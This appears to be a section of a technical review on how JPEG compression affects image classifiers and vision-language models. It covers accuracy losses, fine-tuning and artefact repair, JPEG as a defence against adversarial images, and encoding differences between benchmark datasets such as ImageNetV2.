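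This is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich and colleagues' average loss of 10.7 points at quality 10. With 10,000 photographs, the sampling error of each score is only about half a point, so a loss of that size should have been obvious. The choice of networks does not clearly explain the difference either. Dodge and Karam found VGG-16 the most resilient of their four networks, but the closely related VGG-19 lost more than any other classifier at quality 10 in the later tests. Dodge and Karam plot their results for pictures ranging from nearly perfect to nearly unrecognisable, and on that scale a loss of several points can look minor next to the effects of blur and noise.

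Nayak and Friedland, in *Deep Layers Beware*, also reported that heavy compression reduces accuracy only slightly, but they had trained their models on compressed images. They made ten versions of a dataset, each compressed by a different amount, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained network on each version (that is, continued its training on the new data). They then tested each copy on images compressed by the same amount as those it was fine-tuned on. The table gives accuracy for EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier, at what they call a compression ratio of 0.3.

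| Dataset | Original images | Compressed images | Compressed size, share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 65.2% | 65.5% | 22% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 91.8% | 91.7% | 14% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 85.5% | 84.6% | 33% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.2% | 67.8% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 85.2% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 64% | 35% |

Nayak and Friedland's ratio may be the quality setting divided by 100, which would make 0.3 equal to quality 30. It cannot be a ratio of file sizes, because the files shrank by different amounts. If 0.3 means quality 30, the results on the four sets of larger photographs agree with Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments. Their ResNet-50 originally scored 75.3%. At quality 30, it scored 73.2% without retraining and 76.0% after fine-tuning on JPEGs. Training on compressed images would then be enough to explain why Nayak and Friedland saw so little loss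 of accuracy.

Their data may also have made the task easier. The four sets have between 37 and 397 labels, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. Some of the test sets are also small. DTD has 1,128 test images, so its scores have a sampling error of about 1.4 points and a small loss would not show up.

Even after fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 points on CIFAR-100. Their images are only 32 pixels wide, so one JPEG block covers a sixteenth of the image, and rounding off the block's fine detail can remove much of an object. Storing the noisy images of CIFAR-10-C as JPEGs instead of raw arrays could therefore have badly distorted the benchmark's scores.

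### Vision-language models

Light compression seems to make little difference to how vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, answer questions about a picture's general content. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), compressing pictures at a "level" of 41 changed the answers of only one model, InternVL2.5-78B, affecting 2.7% of its answers about artworks and 5.3% of those about celebrities. The level could be JPEG's quality setting or a scale that runs in the opposite direction, but the compression is moderate either way.

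*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, at JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90 and at a default setting. On MME, a benchmark of general questions, only one pair of models changed order. On a BLINK benchmark task in which models judge which of two marked points is closer to the camera, the ranking changed considerably.

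The rankings could have changed without any model losing much accuracy. The scores Feng and colleagues list for this task are consistent with a test of only 85 questions, and six correct answers separate second place from eighth. If compression changed one or two answers per model, it could reorder most of the list. Their advice to fix the JPEG quality or use lossless files is sensible for such a small test, but the result is weak evidence of how well the models see compressed pictures in general.

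Very heavy compression harms vision-language models. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters at JPEG qualities 1, 3, 5 and 6, all below the lowest setting in ImageNet-C. One older model, Qwen-Chat-7B, scored 311 out of 1,000 on a test of reading text in pictures at quality 6 and 173 at quality 1. With ELIC, a neural network trained to compress images, it scored 467 from files less than half the size of the quality 6 JPEGs.

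Qualities 1 and 3 gave similar results in most of that model's tests because the two settings are almost the same. At quality 1, every JPEG rounding step is at the limit of 255. At quality 3, all the colour steps and 56 of the 64 brightness steps are also at that limit.

When Zhang and colleagues compared versions of InternVL3 with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, the larger models did not consistently lose less from compression. Which model lost least also depended on the test. Averaged over the range of file sizes, JPEG compression lowered Janus-Pro-7B's score by 7 points on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions, and by 23 points on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture. It lowered InternVL3-8B's score by 10 points on SEED-Bench and 7 on POPE.

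### Lost information and unfamiliar artefacts

A model can fail on a compressed picture because the file no longer contains the necessary detail, or because the model has never learned to cope with blocks and smeared colour. Zhang and colleagues express this as a sum. Let $L(X,\theta)$ be the score of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the original images $X$, let $\hat{X}$ be the compressed images, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that would give the best possible score on them. Then

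$$\underbrace{L(X,\theta)-L(\hat{X},\theta)}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{L(X,\theta)-L(\hat{X},\theta^*)}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{L(\hat{X},\theta^*)-L(\hat{X},\theta)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

Better training can close the generalisation gap but not the information gap. Nobody can find $\theta^*$ exactly, so researchers fine-tune the model on compressed images and use the result as an approximation. Any accuracy that fine-tuning recovers must have been available from the compressed file. Accuracy that it doesn't recover may be permanently lost, or the fine-tuning may have been imperfect.

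Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, used this approach for several tasks, including semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each kind of object, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the total area that either covers, and then averages over all kinds. Compression to 0.1 bits per pixel reduced the score from 44.5 to 30.5, and fine-tuning raised it to about 42.

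Those figures are for the GMM hyperprior, a neural compression method that did the least harm to segmentation of the four tested. Janeiro and colleagues did not test JPEG. Their classification figures are for BPG, a newer image format based on video compression. At 0.1 bits per pixel, a Swin-T classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 59.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 73%.

The next table lists these results with JPEG results from Ehrlich and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects, is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the model finds the objects and how accurately it places the boxes. The scores use different scales, so only the last column is comparable between tasks.

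| Model and task | Compression | Original score | Compressed | After fine-tuning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classification | JPEG, quality 10 | 75.3 | 63.4 | 73.2 | 82% |
| Faster R-CNN, detection | JPEG, quality 10 | 35.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 58% |
| HRNetV2, segmentation | JPEG, quality 10 | 40.6 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 63% |
| Swin-T, classification | BPG, 0.1 bits per pixel | 81 | 59.5 | 73 | 63% |
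| Swin-T with UPerNet, segmentation | GMM hyperprior, 0.1 bits per pixel | 44.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SEED-Bench | JPEG, quality 6 or lower | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | JPEG, quality 6 or lower | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 81% |

In six of the seven cases, fine-tuning recovered more than half of the loss, so unfamiliar artefacts were the larger problem. Ehrlich and colleagues' figures need some caution because their models trained for another 200 passes through the data. After this training, ResNet-50 scored 76.6% at quality 90, more than a point above its original score on uncompressed photographs, so some of the gain at quality 10 probably came from the extra training itself. Janeiro and colleagues guarded against this by giving the original model the same amount of extra training on the original images and using whichever version scored higher as the baseline.

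Comparing each fine-tuned classifier's accuracy at high quality with its own accuracy at low quality mostly avoids the problem. Across Ehrlich and colleagues' nine classifiers, accuracy fell by 10.7 points between quality 90 and quality 10 before fine-tuning, and by 3.6 points afterwards. By this measure, retraining removed about two thirds of the loss.

The POPE result may also overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. POPE's F1 score counts correct "yes" answers and penalises missed objects and false alarms. A model that answers "no" to nearly every question gets a very low score, even though about half of its answers may be right. If compression had this effect on Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuning could have raised the score a lot just by making the model answer "yes" more often. SEED-Bench does not have this weakness, and fine-tuning recovered much less there.

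The information lost also depends on how JPEG allocates its bits, as Zheng and colleagues showed by tuning its rounding steps. Their tuned steps recovered 2.2 of the 5.5 points that Swin-T had lost at 2 bits per pixel, without changing the model or making the files larger. On the bird photographs, the tuned steps were generally smaller than JPEG's usual steps for fine patterns and larger for broad patterns. JPEG's usual steps therefore seem to discard some fine detail that these classifiers use.

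### Removing artefacts before classification

Another approach is to repair the picture first and leave the model unchanged. Ehrlich and colleagues tested an existing neural network that tries to turn a compressed picture back into the original. They also trained versions of it for particular models, which they call task-targeted artefact correction. This training adjusts the repair network to reduce the difference between the model's output on the original picture and its output on the repaired one, and it needs no labels.

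The table compares both kinds of repair with fine-tuning. The scores are accuracy for classification, mAP for Faster R-CNN and mIoU for the two segmentation models.

| Model | Quality | No treatment | Fine-tuning | General repair | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classifiers, average (75.8 uncompressed) | 10 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| | 90 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (35.4 uncompressed) | 10 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
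| | 90 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| HRNetV2 segmentation (40.6 uncompressed) | 10 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| | 90 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| MobileNetV2 segmentation (29.5 uncompressed) | 10 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 24.7 |
| | 90 | 29.4 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

General repair did little for most classifiers and made EfficientNet B3 slightly worse at quality 10. Targeted repair came close to fine-tuning for classification and did better for detection. A repair network trained for ResNet-18 raised ResNet-101's accuracy at quality 10 from 66.1% to 71.8%, compared with 73.0% for one trained for ResNet-101. Many of the same artefacts therefore seem to reduce both classifiers' accuracy.

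A repair network cannot restore information missing from the file, though it can fill gaps with what it has learned about photographs in general. When repair improves an unchanged classifier's accuracy, the classifier was failing to use information still in the file. This supports the fine-tuning results without the complication of extra classifier training.

Ehrlich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning lowers accuracy on uncompressed images. They did not publish fine-tuned models' scores on such images, but quality 90 is a close substitute. Seven of the nine classifiers scored higher at quality 90 after fine-tuning than they originally had on uncompressed photographs, and the largest loss was 1.2 points, for EfficientNet B3. The warning is justified for segmentation, where all seven models got worse at quality 90, by 0.6 to 5 points. The MobileNetV2 segmentation model did worse with fine-tuning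 than without it at every quality from 20 upwards.

With repair, a program can skip the extra step for uncompressed images, so their scores need not change. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest recognising these images by file type. But a PNG may contain an image previously saved as a JPEG, so file type does not reliably show whether an image has artefacts. Repair is also slower, because every compressed image has to go through a second network.

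Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches for vision-language models. They trained the part of the model that processes images to produce the same output for a compressed image as it originally did for the uncompressed one. The model also received a label giving the compression method and strength. For a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, this raised JPEG scores on both POPE and SEED-Bench by nearly 13 points, averaged over the range of file sizes. Without the label, the gains were still 11 to 12 points, but they found that this version could hurt performance at larger file sizes, possibly because it corrected for damage that was not there.

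### Training on compressed noise

Most of these experiments used clean photographs, so they do not show whether retraining would also help with noise that JPEG has altered. Nayak and Friedland ran one small test of this by adding strong random noise to pictures. A classifier trained on the noisy pictures scored 79%, compared with 96% for clean ones. When they also compressed the noisy pictures, the score was 76%.

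Nayak and Friedland had hoped that JPEG would remove the noise and raise the score, but it lowered the score by 3 points. That is still small compared with the loss for Ford and colleagues' model, which was trained only on uncompressed noise. If that model lost accuracy mostly because it had never seen compressed noise, saving some of the noisy training images as JPEGs should recover much of the accuracy. Nayak and Friedland's result supports this only weakly, because they do not name the dataset or the compression strength. Nobody seems to have tried the approach with a noise-trained classifier on ImageNet-C.

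## Adversarial images tested after JPEG compression

An adversarial image is a photograph with a small change, often invisible to people, computed to make a particular model give a wrong answer. JPEG compression can erase this change, so saving adversarial images as JPEGs tends to raise a model's accuracy on them, whereas it usually lowers accuracy on randomly corrupted images. Most of this gain disappears when whoever computes the change takes the compression into account.

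### Why rounding can erase a small change

Researchers usually limit how much an attack may change any pixel value. With a limit of 1, each red, green and blue value changes by at most 1 level out of 255. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20 levels.

At quality 75, JPEG rounds each brightness coefficient to a multiple of a step between 5 and 61. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so an adversarial change of at most 1 level per pixel alters a block's 64 brightness coefficients by at most 1 on average (as a root mean square). Many of a photograph's fine coefficients are close to zero. With a step of 31, a change from 3 to 4 is lost because both values round to zero. With a limit of 10 levels per pixel, the coefficients can change by up to 10 on average, and many more of them end up past the rounding boundary at 15.5.

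Some small changes survive compression because a coefficient just below a rounding boundary can cross it, which turns a change of 1 into a change of 31. If coefficients were spread evenly between boundaries, about one in 31 would cross, and the average change would be the same after rounding as before. Erasing the change therefore depends on many coefficients being near zero, well away from a boundary.

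Colour averaging may matter too. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, found that even JPEG quality 100, where every rounding step is 1, removed much of the effect of the smallest changes to CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that these changes were mostly in the colour values, which JPEG averages at any quality setting. Some changes may instead have been smaller than one pixel level, so storing the pixels as whole numbers would have removed them without any compression. Testing the same images saved as PNGs would distinguish between the two explanations.

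An adversarial change fools a model because its pattern exploits that model's weaknesses, so disturbing the pattern usually helps. Random noise has no such pattern and is too strong for light compression to remove.

### Larger changes survive compression

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) measured the effect on OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They shrank and cropped the ImageNet validation photographs, computed adversarial versions with limits of 1, 5 and 10 levels, and saved these as JPEGs at quality 75. OverFeat's accuracy on the original photographs was 58%.

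| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG compression recovered most of the accuracy lost to the smallest adversarial changes but little of the accuracy lost to the largest, though even the largest are barely visible to an untrained eye. In one example, OverFeat correctly labelled a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. A change of 1 level changed the label to "rock crab" with 93% confidence, and JPEG compression restored "agama" with 96%.

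They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the pixel changes JPEG had made to each adversarial image, shuffled them into random positions and added them to the image instead of compressing it. With a limit of 1 level, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%. The benefit therefore depends on where JPEG makes its changes, not just on their size.

### JPEG as a defence

Results like these led researchers to propose compressing every image before classification, as a defence against adversarial images. Das and colleagues also retrained models on compressed images so that compression would do less harm. In a follow-up, *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) compressed different blocks of each picture at randomly chosen qualities and combined several retrained models. They reported that their methods stopped up to 98% of some kinds of adversarial changes to ImageNet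 photographs, but they had computed those changes without taking compression into account.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, found JPEG less promising. Retraining a ResNet-50 on JPEGs of quality 75 greatly improved its accuracy on adversarial images computed for the original network. But JPEG was a weak defence against new images computed for the retrained network, even though the computation did not account for the compression step.

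Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, accounted for JPEG compression when generating their adversarial images. They tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the model's accuracy when the attack changed no pixel value by more than 1 level. Each row uses one set of images, tested without compression and at three JPEG quality settings.

| Test images | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
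|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial, for the model alone | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial, for the model with quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial, for all four settings together | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

JPEG compression at quality 25 is a good defence only against adversarial images computed without allowing for it. Accuracy on those images is 52.0%, just 8 points below the score for the original photographs at the same quality. Accuracy falls to 12.9% when the images are computed to allow for the compression.

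Without JPEG compression, the images computed for quality 25 did little harm, and the model still scored 62.2%. Saving those images at quality 25 lowers measured robustness. JPEG can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on which combination of model and file format the images were designed to fool.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-evaluated the defences that Guo and colleagues had tested, including JPEG, all of which alter the image before classification. The strongest defence had kept accuracy above 60%, but accuracy fell to 0% once the evaluation accounted for the alteration.

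### Random noise as a check on a defence

Ford and colleagues proposed testing defences on random noise as a simpler way to detect those that only appear to work. They tested several published defences for ImageNet models, including JPEG compression, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

They expected a real improvement to show up there because, for a linear model, the two kinds of robustness are directly linked. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$, below one half, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

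$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A defence that doubled this distance would let the model tolerate noise twice as strong at the same error rate. Ford and colleagues found that neural networks come close to this relationship. If JPEG had really moved errors further away, accuracy on noisy images should have risen as well.

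The noise test can be wrong in both directions. Ford and colleagues describe a model for handwritten digits that withstood small adversarial changes but was no better on noise. Lieberman and colleagues found that fairly heavy JPEG compression improved an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy images, so a defence could pass the test and still fail against adversarial images. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a defence, but measuring how well the defence works requires an evaluation that accounts for compression.

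### Compression defences tested in 2025

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, repeated the comparison with two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Most of their tests used all 50,000 validation photographs, and some used a smaller sample. On JPEG-compressed images with no adversarial change, the ResNet-50 scored 70.3% and ViT-B/16 scored 74.8%. The next table gives their accuracy on adversarial images after JPEG compression. For adversarial images designed to account for compression, it gives the lowest score from several tests.

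| Largest change per pixel value | ResNet-50, compression ignored | ResNet-50, accounted for | ViT-B/16, compression ignored | ViT-B/16, accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.7% | 5.2% | 36.9% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 60.8% | 0.2% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 49.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

ResNet-50 looks far more robust than ViT-B/16 when the adversarial images are computed without accounting for JPEG compression. At a limit of 8 levels, it leads by 45 points, but both models score almost zero when the images are computed with compression taken into account. A ranking based on images computed without accounting for compression would mostly reflect how easily JPEG disrupts the changes computed for each model.

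Compressing an image repeatedly can make the score even more misleading. In one test with a limit of 8 levels, 50 rounds of JPEG compression appeared to keep the ResNet-50's accuracy at 67.9%. A better evaluation of the same 50 rounds gave 7.1%, close to the 5.5% for a single round.

Räber and colleagues also tested neural networks trained to compress images, and some did better than JPEG. They attribute this to realism, meaning how closely the decompressed images resemble natural photographs. Realistic methods fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the original detail has been lost. One method, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. With a limit of 4 levels, the ResNet-50 scored 34.5% with high realism and 16.3% with low realism.

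Part of that gap exists without any adversarial change, since the two settings scored 61.7% and 46.0% on ordinary photographs. But high realism also preserved a larger share of the original accuracy (56% against 35%), which supports their explanation. The absolute scores are less certain, because in a separate test on 5,000 photographs, a longer search for harmful changes reduced the high-realism score from 36.1% to 19.2%. An even longer search might reduce it further.

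When Räber and colleagues added CRDR compression to 11 of the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarial robustness, every model became less accurate. Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points with a limit of 8 levels. This test did not include JPEG, but it suggests that compression can remove detail that robust models need.

### Compression before or after the change

Compression can erase an adversarial change only if the image is compressed after the change is added. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) tested compression before and after the attack, using CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 that scored 79% on clean images. Adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to 23%, and compressing the changed images raised it to 46%. When the changes were computed and added after compression, accuracy was 8%.

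Evans and colleagues conclude that compressing first makes a model much easier to fool, but the 8% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Their default settings allow changes of different sizes with and without compression, and they give the accuracy without compression as 23% in one place and 10% in another. In a separate comparison with equal limits on the changes, compressing first made less difference, lowering accuracy from 42.1% to 38.2% with a limit of about 5 levels and from 22.8% to 19.5% with a limit of about 10.

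### What a score on saved JPEGs measures

Write $f$ for the classifier, $J$ for JPEG compression and $x$ for a photograph with correct label $y$. Let $\delta_f$ be a change computed for the classifier alone, within a size limit $\epsilon$. The accuracy on the saved files is

$$A = \mathbb{P}\big[f(J(x+\delta_f)) = y\big]$$

The robustness of the classifier and compression together is the share of photographs that they label correctly under every allowed change:

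$$R(f\circ J) = \mathbb{P}\big[f(J(x+\delta)) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

Since $\delta_f$ is only one of the allowed changes, $R(f\circ J)$ cannot be higher than $A$. The classifier's own robustness, $R(f)$, is measured without $J$, and no similar inequality relates it to $A$.

In Shin and Song's results at quality 25, the model scored 52.0% on the compressed images ($A$), but its robustness was at most 12.9% with compression and at most 1.6% without it. Someone who received only the JPEG files and took 52.0% as the model's robustness would greatly overestimate it in both cases.

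To measure the robustness of the model alone, researchers should compute the adversarial changes for that model and keep the images in memory or in a lossless format. PNG files with 8 bits per colour value preserve changes of whole levels but round off smaller ones, which floating-point arrays can store. If the system compresses its inputs, researchers should compute changes that account for compression at the quality the system uses, and report the result as the robustness of the whole system.

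## File encoding as an unnoticed difference between natural image test sets

Two sets of ordinary photographs can differ in their JPEG settings as well as in their subjects, and this may change a model's score even if nobody looking at the pictures would notice the difference in settings. ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, is a good test case because every model scored lower on it and a version with different JPEG settings exists. Encoding probably explains little of that drop, but many networks do pick up JPEG settings, and this has distorted tests of programs that detect AI-generated images.

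### ImageNetV2 and its re-encoded version

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether years of tuning models on one test set had inflated their scores. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of nearly all the original validation images, and followed the original labelling process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the best model, from 82.9% to 72.2%.

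In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), five trained people were equally accurate on the original and new ImageNet photographs, while all the models did worse on the new ones. A difference in encoding could produce this pattern, because people would not see it. Such a difference could easily have arisen when Recht and colleagues resized the new photographs to the most common size in the original set, before asking online workers to check the labels. A program that resizes a JPEG has to decode it and save it again, and their description of this step gives no JPEG settings. Their follow-up experiments on ImageNet did not test encoding as an explanation.

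The re-encoded version of ImageNetV2 has JPEG settings similar to those of the original ImageNet files. The 204-model project, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested models on both versions of ImageNetV2 and used the re-encoded one by default. Its main results table has only one ImageNetV2 column, so anyone who wants each model's accuracy on both versions has to calculate it from the project's released predictions.

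One published figure does allow a rough comparison. The project estimates that an ordinary model with 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet would lose 8.6 points on the re-encoded ImageNetV2. None of Recht and colleagues' models was that accurate, but their scores closely follow a curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

Here $a_{\text{orig}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are a model's accuracies on the old and new photographs, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Fitting the curve to the seven neural networks in their main table gives $u \approx 0.95$ and $v \approx -0.31$. For a model with 88.3% accuracy on the old photographs, the curve predicts 79.4% on the new ones, a loss of 8.9 points. A logistic curve, which is closer to the project's method, predicts a loss of 8.5 points.

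The drop therefore seems to be about the same size with either encoding. This estimate extends the curve more than five points beyond the most accurate model and assumes that Recht and colleagues tested the first version of the files. It could easily miss an effect of half a point, but an effect of several points should have been visible.

Other evidence also suggests encoding had a small effect. Ehrlich and colleagues' nine classifiers lost only about 1 point of accuracy at JPEG quality 50 and 11 points at quality 10. Photographs saved at quality 10 have obvious blocks, which Recht and colleagues would probably have noticed because they looked at every picture in the new set.

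How they selected the photographs mattered far more. For each candidate, they recorded the share of workers who picked it as an example of its label, then used these shares to build three test sets. The average share for the original validation photographs was 71%.

| Selection rule | Average share of workers who picked the photograph | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
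| Same distribution of shares as the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest shares for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

The three ImageNetV2 test sets come from the same pool of Flickr photographs and presumably went through the same processing, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. Their file sizes are also consistent with similar compression. In vaishaal's *ImageNetV2*, a public copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, each archive is 1.25 or 1.26 gigabytes, or about 125 kilobytes per photograph.

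Recht and colleagues found a similar drop on CIFAR-10, where encoding is an unlikely cause. They took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, a larger collection that contains an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 picture. The old and new pictures should therefore have gone through the same processing, but common networks still lost about 8 points. They also trained networks to tell the old pictures from the new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Repeating that test on ImageNet with both encodings would show whether a network can tell the new files from the old ones, and whether re-encoding makes this harder.

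An encoding effect too small to explain the drop could still affect comparisons between models. In the 204-model project, the best models trained on extra data scored only 1 to 2 points higher on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, so a half-point difference due to encoding would matter.

It can also be hard to tell which files a researcher used. The archive names in the Hugging Face copy do not indicate the encoding, and the change log for TensorFlow's *imagenet v2* describes the second release only as "Files updated". Two papers that report ImageNetV2 accuracy may have used images with different pixel values.

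### Recovering JPEG settings from a network's features

Many programs use a pretrained network as a visual encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Pictures with similar content should have similar features, whatever their file settings. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*.

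In one experiment, researchers saved ImageNet photographs at JPEG quality 75, 85 or 95, with or without chroma subsampling, giving six settings. They chose the setting for each training photograph at random, so it was unrelated to what the photograph showed. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting using only the features from an image encoder, which they left unchanged. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

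For some encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for contrastive vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with their captions, and generally lowest for self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. The photographs were already JPEGs before the experiment, and they were resized after compression as part of the encoders' usual preparation. Traces of the last save were therefore still detectable despite the earlier compression and the resizing.

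A network can contain information about JPEG settings without using it to recognise objects. To test whether the settings affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a photograph by finding the reference photographs with the most similar features. They varied which reference photographs had the same JPEG setting as the test photograph.

When all the reference photographs had one setting and the test photograph had another, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the settings matched. Giving the reference photographs random settings had a similarly small effect. Accuracy changed much more when the setting was tied to the label. In one test, only the reference photographs with the correct label shared the test photograph's setting, and in another, only those with wrong labels did. The difference in accuracy between these two tests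 was large for the most sensitive encoders. JPEG compression had more influence than sharpening or resizing.

Changing the encoding of a whole test set most resembles the tests with small effects, which is consistent with the estimate for ImageNetV2. The effect could be larger if encoding varies with the label, for instance if most photographs of one bird species came from a website that compresses heavily. It also depends on the encoder. These experiments are therefore not enough to predict how much encoding changes scores on another benchmark, such as ImageNet-C.

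Image encoders' features also contain some information about the camera that took a photograph. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of Flickr photographs to hide what they showed, then trained classifiers to identify the camera's manufacturer from the features. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time, but the classifiers were more than 20% accurate with every vision-language encoder and more than 30% accurate with some.

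They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether encoders could find a photograph's partner among many others. One encoder was almost perfect when the wrong options came from a different type of camera than the given photograph, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type. Photographs collected in different years could therefore differ in ways that affect a model even if their JPEG settings are identical.

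### How training makes networks sensitive to JPEG settings

A network can learn to detect JPEG settings during training if they help predict the label. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the association between JPEG settings and labels in ImageNet's training data using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly associated. It was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-label ImageNet and 0.067 in the full collection of nearly 22,000 labels. Networks trained on the full collection were also more sensitive to JPEG settings.

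Part of these small values comes from chance, because Cramér's V is above zero in any finite sample. For $n$ photographs with $r$ labels and fewer JPEG settings than labels, unrelated properties would give

$$V \approx \sqrt{\frac{r-1}{n}}$$

This is about 0.03 for the 1,000-label set and 0.04 for the full collection. The measured values are higher, so there seems to be a real but weak link, and it still appears stronger in the full collection. But the full collection has many more photographs and labels, either of which could affect how sensitive a network becomes.

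Stojnić and colleagues therefore created links of different strengths between JPEG settings and ImageNet labels. They assigned one of 22 settings to each label, then saved each training photograph with either its label's setting or a random one. The link was stronger when a larger share of photographs had their label's setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on the resulting images.

Strongly linking JPEG settings to the labels during training reduced accuracy on ordinary test photographs but increased it on those saved with the same assigned settings. The network had partly learned to recognise the file settings instead of the object. It also became better at detecting resizing and camera details, although its training had linked only JPEG settings to the labels.

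When every training photograph had a random JPEG setting, which removed the link entirely, the network's features gave almost no information about JPEG settings, less than after training on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that the original link, though weak, makes networks sensitive to these settings. But training on randomly compressed photographs also teaches a network to ignore compression, so removing the link may not be the only cause of the drop.

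Another of their experiments fits this second explanation. They trained networks on AI-generated pictures of ImageNet objects, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The shared settings gave no information about the labels, yet the networks were about as sensitive to JPEG as those trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the image generator reproduced compression traces from its training photographs. The networks may also have remained sensitive because they were never trained on one kind of object at many settings.

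A network can detect JPEG settings in its early layers without this affecting its final answer. In the ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the settings were easiest to identify from the middle layers and harder to identify from the deeper ones. When the settings in the training data were strongly linked to the class labels, they kept getting easier to identify towards the last layers. An ordinary classifier seems to discard much of this information before it assigns a label, which may be why light compression usually reduces its accuracy so little.

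Varying the training pictures can reduce the sensitivity. When Stojnić and colleagues added random colour changes, greyscale and blur to a ResNet-50's training, its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions of objects), and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains may have little to do with JPEG, because greyscale training pictures could by themselves help a network recognise sketches.

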